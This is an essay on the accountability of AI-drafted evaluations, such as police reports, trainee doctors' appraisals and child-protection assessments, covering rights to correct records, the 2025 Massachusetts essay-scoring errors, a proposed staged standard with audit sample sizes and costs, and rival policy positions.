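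Limited storage is a poor reason for not saving drafts. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need roughly 300 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storage is a more reasonable concern for recordings, because an hour of video can easily take up a gigabyte.

The risk to privacy is more serious. If a social worker deletes a false report of suicidal thoughts, the saved original draft still contains it. Source recordings contain other details that nobody needed to write down. An institution that keeps every draft and recording has to protect a second, more revealing file about the same person, and somebody may eventually mistake the draft for the record.

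A trail could also make signers less candid. Farrow might hesitate to type "I found him hard to read" into the software if Wilk could later request her notes. An officer might leave a doubtful sentence alone because deleting it would invite questions in court. California's rule that drafts are not the officer's statement should ease the officer's worry, but it doesn't address Farrow's. We can only guess how large either effect would be. Some people may also switch to a chatbot that keeps no trail.

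### Correcting an opinion

In Europe, Wilk's right to see and challenge the evaluation rests partly on a court ruling about an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times and then asked the examining institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute withheld his exam script, arguing that it was not personal data. In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that his answers and any comments the examiner had made on them were personal data. The court reasoned that personal data includes opinions as well as facts, and that an examiner's comments concern the candidate because they assess his performance and can affect him.

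Nowak won, but the court said that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers afterwards, because those answers accurately show what the candidate knew on the day. It said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of the pages, or if the comments didn't accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

The example about comments could matter a good deal for AI drafts. When the software wrote "pattern of delayed escalation", Farrow had not evaluated how Wilk escalated, so the phrase did not record her judgment. Wilk could argue that this alone made it inaccurate. Farrow's hospital would answer that she adopted the judgment by signing. The court had a human examiner in mind, and its ruling does not resolve this dispute.

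British law gives Wilk a simpler argument. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". Under the ICO's guidance, an opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. Wilk would therefore do best to challenge the word "pattern", which the forms contradict. The statement that he "would benefit from greater confidence" is much harder to challenge because the hospital could fairly call it an opinion, although it would struggle to say whose. If the hospital refused to remove the statement, Wilk could ask it to add one of his own, because the law also lets people complete incomplete data.

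Wilk would struggle to prove his case because the forms are gone, and he might never see the text. British law exempts references given in confidence for employment or training from the right of access, so a hospital that sent the evaluation as a confidential reference could withhold it. He would still have the right to correct the reference, but he would have to guess what it said.

American students have a narrower right. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) lets them or their parents inspect education records and ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing. But the law's sponsors explained that year that they did not intend hearings to decide whether a grade was deserved, and courts have followed them. If the office records a teacher's B as a C, a student can use FERPA to ask for a correction, but not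 to argue that the essay deserved an A.

This distinction assumes that one person decided on the grade before another recorded it. If a teacher accepts a grade that software proposed, the school will presumably treat it as the teacher's decision, even if the software misread the essay. The student would then depend on whatever appeals procedure the school has. A student who loses a FERPA hearing may add a statement to the record, and the school must include that statement whenever it discloses the disputed part. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue to enforce FERPA, so they have to complain to the Department of Education.

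### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025 AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, and the state corrected them within weeks because a teacher had read the essays. NBC10 Boston reported the story that September. After the state sent schools their preliminary results over the summer, a third-grade teacher in Lowell read her pupils' essays and noticed that some of the scores did not fit the writing. She told her principal, who told the district.

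Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, then read about 1,000 of the district's essays. She found some that had lost points for no good reason, including one that got zero instead of six out of seven. The district alerted the state education department. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, identified roughly 1,400 wrongly scored essays, and the department notified the 145 districts that had at least one. The state had all the essays rescored and corrected the data in August. It attributed the errors to a "temporary technical issue" in the process.

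The state already had people check 10% of the essays that AI scored. If the errors were spread evenly, that sample would have included about 140 of the bad scores, but the check did not stop the scores from reaching schools. Perhaps the fault arose after the check, or perhaps readers noticed discrepancies and nobody connected them.

If schools had received only the scores, they would probably not have noticed the errors, which averaged about ten essays per district, too few to visibly change most districts' results. A child with a zero would have looked like one who couldn't write or had a bad day, and the parents would have had no essay to compare with the score. Some other check might have found the fault later, but the one that worked depended on someone who had both the essay and the score, knew what a good essay by an eight- or nine-year-old looks like, and had time to object before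 the results were final.

People who know what happened rarely get to compare a written evaluation with its sources. Wilk knew what had happened that night in November, but nobody showed him the draft beside the forms. The supervisor who wrote the November form also knew, but never saw the draft the software produced from it.

### Where the copies go

The Massachusetts correction came before the state published its final results, so there were few copies to correct. Suppose instead that Wilk's old hospital agrees, after five years, to delete the word "pattern". Under the GDPR, the hospital must report the deletion to every organisation to which it disclosed the evaluation, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Wilk asks, it must also tell him which organisations those are.

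The hospital writes to the credentials committee, which replaces its copy of the evaluation. But a committee member had copied the phrase into the committee's notes, which are accurate in the sense that they record what the committee read. The committee could reasonably refuse to rewrite the notes and attach the correction instead. If it has already sent them to another hospital, it must also decide whether to tell that hospital. Each step depends on somebody knowing that a copy exists. FERPA does not require American schools to notify earlier recipients of a correction, and a student's added statement accompanies only later disclosures.

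Saved AI drafts are also copies, and they can survive after a police report is expunged, or erased from the record. If the police force uses Axon's records system, expunging the report also deletes the draft. If the force keeps its reports in another company's system, any saved draft is in Axon's evidence store. It stays there for as long as the footage is kept or indefinitely, depending on the settings, and a draft with no linked footage can't be deleted at all.

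Deletion can also remove too much. If a force seals part of a report by redacting the narrative, Axon's records software deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded it. That protects the person's privacy, but it may destroy the only evidence of how an error got into the report.

Even a correction that reaches every copy may come too late. The committee may already have turned Wilk down and given the post to someone else. A defendant may have pleaded guilty because of a report that the police later amend.

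Readers can also keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Similarly, a committee member who once read about Wilk's "delayed escalation" may still be cautious about him even after the file has been corrected.

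## What a standard for AI-drafted evaluations would require

Professional standards already cover tests, exams and hiring tools, but mostly don't cover written evaluations. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), which co-publishes the testing *Standards*, is preparing a new edition. The revision was on track for public comment in early autumn, according to NCME's June *President’s Message* (2026). In the August message, NCME's president described a new task force on responsible AI that was still planning its checklists and examples. In personnel psychology, the guidance recommended by PTCMW, a Washington association of testing specialists, dates from 2023 and covers choosing employees but not appraising them.

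Ofqual (2024), England's exams regulator, updated its AI policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Ofqual does not let AI alone decide a student's mark, as Joanna Williamson explains in her working paper for the regulator, *Principles of AI use in marking*.

A standard for written evaluations could borrow from all of this. The table sets out one proposal, which nobody has tried in full, and lists the duties in the order people would carry them out.

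| Stage | Duty | Does existing guidance contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | State the purpose and check that the drafts suit it | Yes, for tests and in medical education |
| Before drafting | The signer files a short judgment of their own | Partly: many advisers say to form a view first, but not to file it |
| In the draft | Tie every evaluative claim to its evidence | Partly, as advice to managers |
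| At signature | Test reviewers with planted errors | Barely: one police product has an optional version |
| Afterwards | Anchor set, subgroup checks, drafting trail, route to correction | Each exists somewhere, mostly in testing or in law |

### The five stages in Wilk's case

Before buying the software, Farrow's hospital would write down what the evaluations are for, in this case planning a trainee's next year. Two doctors would then compare a sample of trial drafts with the forms they were based on. They would soon notice that every draft listed a weakness, and the hospital could allow "nothing to record" under that heading.

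This stage has the most support in existing guidance. AAMC's *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), written by an international committee for teachers of medical students, recommends that schools pilot and validate assessment tools and keep human judgment in high-stakes decisions. Policies for qualified trainees like Wilk cover less. OHSU (2026), a medical university in Oregon, forbids staff from entering trainees' evaluations into tools it has not approved. The *Position Statement and Guiding Principles for the Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Queen's University in Canada calls for meaningful human oversight and approved platforms but sets no test that an AI-drafted evaluation must pass. A hospital that followed both policies could protect Wilk's privacy and still file the wrong sentence about him.

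The hospital would also print the purpose at the top of each evaluation. Five years later, the credentials committee would see that nobody had checked the text for use in hiring. It could still read the evaluation but would have a reason to ask for more information.

Before opening an AI draft, Farrow would file her own assessment in two or three lines, including how long she had worked with the trainee. The Association of American Medical Colleges already tells people who write recommendation letters to use AI only to express an assessment they have formed through direct observation. With that assessment on file, the committee would know that Farrow had spent two weeks with Wilk and knew of no safety concerns, so it could tell that the "pattern" did not come from her.

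In the draft, each evaluative claim would link to the forms and show how many of them support it. The entry on escalation would read something like "one late call, on one form of eleven; two forms missing", with the supervisor's remark about good reflection beside it. The link has to lead to the form itself, not to a model's account of its reasoning, which, as Williamson notes, may not match the process that produced the output. The software would drop any claim without a link unless Farrow supplied evidence herself, such as something she saw in September.

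When doctors sign the drafts, the hospital would be responsible for testing them on drafts with planted errors and reporting the results for groups of doctors. If doctors missed too many errors, the hospital would have to give them more time or better links, and if that didn't help, stop using the drafts for that purpose.

Wilk would get the signed evaluation and the forms together, with perhaps two weeks to object before the hospital filed anything. This may be the easiest safeguard to provide. The hospital would keep the forms for as long as the evaluation, rerun its anchor set whenever the supplier changed the model, and send any correction to everyone who had received the text. It would also compare evaluations across groups of trainees. On a smaller scale, AAMC advises letter writers to compare AI drafts across applicants for differences in tone and strength of language.

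### Scaling the duties

Applying all of these requirements to a note that a manager will delete next month would be excessive. For exam marking, Williamson says that the evidence required should increase with the stakes and with how far AI influences the result. Permanent records need slightly broader criteria. An institution could ask how much harm a wrong judgment would do, how long and how widely people will reuse it, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The most worrying answer should determine how much evidence is required, because averaging the answers would rate a short-lived note that might lead to a child losing their home as a moderate risk.

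| | Private coaching note | Annual appraisal | Child-protection assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | An awkward conversation | Lost pay, promotion or job | Injury to a child, or needless separation from parents |
| Reuse | None, if the manager deletes it | Later managers, for years | Courts and other agencies |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, within days | In part | Often not |
| Before adoption | State the purpose | Audit a sample of drafts | Audit, plus outside review |
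| Who writes the judgment | AI may draft it | AI may draft it once the manager has filed a view | The social worker; AI may transcribe and find evidence |
| Reviewer tests | None | Yearly, across many managers | For every team, on closed cases |
| Subject's check | On request | Before filing | Before filing, unless this endangers the child |

The rule for child protection restricts AI drafting, partly because evidence is lacking. A report published by Social Work England (2025) found AI "not yet reliable in predicting risk" or making decisions in children's and adults' services. Models have improved since, so that finding alone can't settle the matter. But Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers found no clear consensus on appropriate use in statutory settings. According to Local Government Lawyer, the institute wants regulators and councils to write guidance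 for those settings, with an advisory board of people who have drawn on care. A council could lift the restriction if a trial in child protection showed that social workers with AI drafts judged risk at least as well as those without.

A record can also move between columns. If a manager pastes a coaching note into an appraisal, the note should then meet the requirements for appraisals. Wilk's evaluation would start near the middle column and move to the right when the committee requested it. The training programme would then have to check the text against the forms again, or tell the committee that it hadn't.

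### How many records an audit needs

Suppose a hospital group audits 150 randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors. If 2% of all its drafts had serious errors, the chance of this result would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. The group can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 2%. To say with the same confidence that it is below about 1%, the group would need to find no serious errors in about 300 drafts.

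A single error among the 150 would raise the upper bound to about 3%. To bring it back to 2%, the group would have to audit 236 drafts in total and find no second error. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after finding no errors in 150 drafts is about 4%.

Farrow's programme produces fourteen evaluations a year, so reaching 150 would take almost eleven years. She could instead check all fourteen, which would tell her a lot about this year's evaluations but very little about next year's.

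Comparing groups takes many more records. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Records needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
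| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore requires 3,140 records in total, about as many as 225 programmes the size of Farrow's produce in a year. If only one trainee in ten had studied abroad, the total would rise to about 8,700. Somebody would also have to rate how favourable each narrative is, because the formula uses a number for every record.

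A swap test needs a far smaller sample because both drafts describe the same trainee, so differences between trainees cancel out. If ratings of the two versions correlate at .90, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 × (1 − .90), or 0.2, and about 157 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.10. But a swap test can't find bias that was already in the forms, so the large comparison is still necessary.

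### Who could run the larger checks

Suppliers are well placed to run swap tests and rerun anchor sets, since they know when a model changes and can produce thousands of drafts overnight. But they profit from a good result, and that result may not hold for a buyer with a different purpose. Suppliers also usually can't see what signers change or what readers later do with the text.

A regulator would be more independent. It could require suppliers to publish their results and could set a minimum for everyone. Exams in England have such a regulator, but appraisals don't. Data protection authorities come closest, though they mostly check whether an organisation handled information lawfully.

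Pooled audits look like the best way to do the subgroup check. Training programmes that use the same software could each rate their own evaluations and share only the ratings, the trainees' groups and the model version, which would keep the texts private. The analysts should compare trainees within each programme. Otherwise, if a strict hospital employs many doctors from abroad, its strictness would look like bias in the software. According to Eichler, the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a What Works Centre for AI in public services. Such a centre could host the pooled data.

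Pooling can hide one bad hospital among 225, so each institution would still need to check some of its own drafts and test its own reviewers. Williamson expects AI marking to be more viable where it is used repeatedly on similar tasks and candidates, which justifies the investment in evidence. The same is probably true of evaluations. A firm with thirty employees and its own appraisal form has nobody to pool with. It would do better to let managers write the judgment and have AI tidy it.

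### Two rival proposals

Most advice to employers relies on managers to check the AI's draft. Western Growers' *Best Practices* (2026), from an American farm trade association, advises managers to give the software concrete evidence, verify every claim before finalizing the review, remove names and other identifying details, and look for uneven wording, such as "abrasive" for one person and "direct" for another. Some advisers go further. David Walton, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that managers should start from human writing, and Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them* passes on similar advice to use AI to refine drafts that managers have already written.

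A manager can follow this advice tomorrow at almost no cost, and it may be about right for a small firm. Its weakness is that a manager like Farrow would say she had done the verifying, and the employer would never find out whether she had.

In a more ambitious proposal, Dellarocas would have AI search project records for moments that show what an employee did, such as the memo in which someone caught a flawed assumption, instead of writing prose. The employee would see these episodes first and choose which to include. Managers would read the original documents and do all the interpreting, and AI would never produce a rating. A manager would ask "What moment this quarter best revealed your strategic thinking?" instead of asking for a score.

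This addresses the root cause of what went wrong with Wilk, because the reader sees the November form itself rather than a phrase about it. It also gives the person being evaluated a part in the process, which seems to matter to employees. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026), a review of nine studies, found that better technical performance did not by itself make employees think AI appraisals were fair, while transparency and employee involvement helped.

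But choosing which moments to show is a judgment, and software would make the first selection. Much good work also leaves no document. Wilk calmed a frightened family, and the only record of it is one supervisor's comment. *Generative AI on Wall Street (2025)* similarly warns that when managers ask AI to rate a colleague's communication from emails and chats, those messages capture only certain aspects of performance. Dellarocas would sensibly exclude private messages to prevent surveillance, but much of the mentoring he hopes to find probably happens in them.

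A bigger difficulty arises in jobs where mistakes hurt people, because an employee who controls the portfolio will leave those mistakes out. That hardly matters when a bank is looking for what makes someone exceptional, but a hospital also needs to know who calls for help too late. The hospital could use Dellarocas's method for strengths and add a rule that safety incidents are included even if the trainee objects, with the trainee's reply attached.

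### Cost, delay and box-ticking

All the duties together could easily use up the time that drafting saves. A hospital group that files 1,000 evaluations a year and saves 25 minutes on each, roughly what BCG reports for its forms, would save about 417 hours a year.

| | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Saved by AI drafting | 417 |
| Signers' own notes, 2 minutes each | −33 |
| Following links to the evidence, 5 minutes each | −83 |
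| Audit of 150 drafts by two doctors, 20 minutes each | −100 |
| Left over | about 200 |

The group keeps nearly half of the time saved, before subtracting the time spent on reviewer tests. Farrow's programme alone would save less than six hours a year, so it would never recover the time spent on an audit of that size. It would have to rely on somebody else's audit of the same software and template, or do without the drafts.

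AI could take over some of the checking. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), AI judges assessed AI-written personnel documents and gave almost exactly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with complete agreement on six of seven subjective questions about career statements. But a judge that missed every omission would be just as consistent, so people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts.

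Delay can cause harm when a child is at risk or a trainee needs a decision. In urgent cases, an institution could immediately file a short factual record marked as awaiting evaluation, and complete the other steps later.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Within a year, Farrow's three lines might become "good trainee, no concerns" for all fourteen people, and doctors might click every link without reading the forms. The best protection is to judge each duty by whether it helps reviewers catch more planted errors. A hospital could have half its doctors write a note before reading the draft and the other half skip the note. If both groups caught about as many errors after a couple of rounds, the hospital should drop the note requirement.

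Planting errors in live drafts risks leaving some of them in the permanent record. Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors a year, doctors miss half, and the step that removes the missed ones fails once in a hundred times. On average, the hospital would then put a false statement into somebody's file every two years. Because the hospital planted the error deliberately, this would be very hard to explain to the person concerned. Using closed cases in a separate session avoids this risk but makes the test less realistic. That tradeoff is clearly worthwhile for child protection and probably for appraisals as well.

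### Stricter rules for software than for people

Under the proposal, software would have to meet a higher standard than people who write evaluations by hand. Williamson sets out both sides of the general argument. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues hold that people expect more transparency from AI than human decision-makers can provide. Jocelyn Maclure replies that this compares software with a lone human mind, when societies have built institutions to make up for the failings of individuals. Judges have procedures and appeals, for example, and Williamson adds that exam markers have training, mark schemes and monitoring.

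Maclure's reply works well for exams but much less well for appraisals, because most employers have few checks on the managers who write them. The complaint about a double standard is therefore strongest in ordinary workplaces.

A fair response would be to apply some of the duties to evaluations written by people too. A manager who calls an employee "unreliable" should also have to cite an occasion, and the employee should be able to respond before the evaluation is filed. The hospital could also plant errors in drafts by junior doctors. Anchor sets for new model versions would still apply only to software. So would the audit before adoption, because one faulty product can put the same mistake into thousands of files before anyone compares them.

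### What each position would make of it

Supporters of sign-off could accept the signer's note, the links and the drafting trail, all of which make a signature more credible. They would probably reject a compulsory audit for ordinary appraisals as disproportionate. Some would find planted errors insulting to professionals. But their position depends on signers noticing mistakes, so they would need to propose another way to test whether signers do.

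Supporters of validation would accept nearly all of the proposal but ask for more. They would want pass marks fixed before the trial and new evidence before the evaluations were used for a new purpose, whereas the proposal requires only a recheck against the forms. They would also require a hospital to carry out the audit even if its doctors had promised to read carefully.

Supporters of restriction would welcome the rule that a social worker writes the conclusions about risk, and would extend it to other judgments, such as a police officer's account of an arrest or a verdict on a doctor's fitness to practise. Those who think of an evaluation as testimony would deny that a successful trial could ever justify lifting the rule. They could also ask why Farrow needs a draft once she has read the forms and written down what she thinks, and with fourteen trainees she might not need one.
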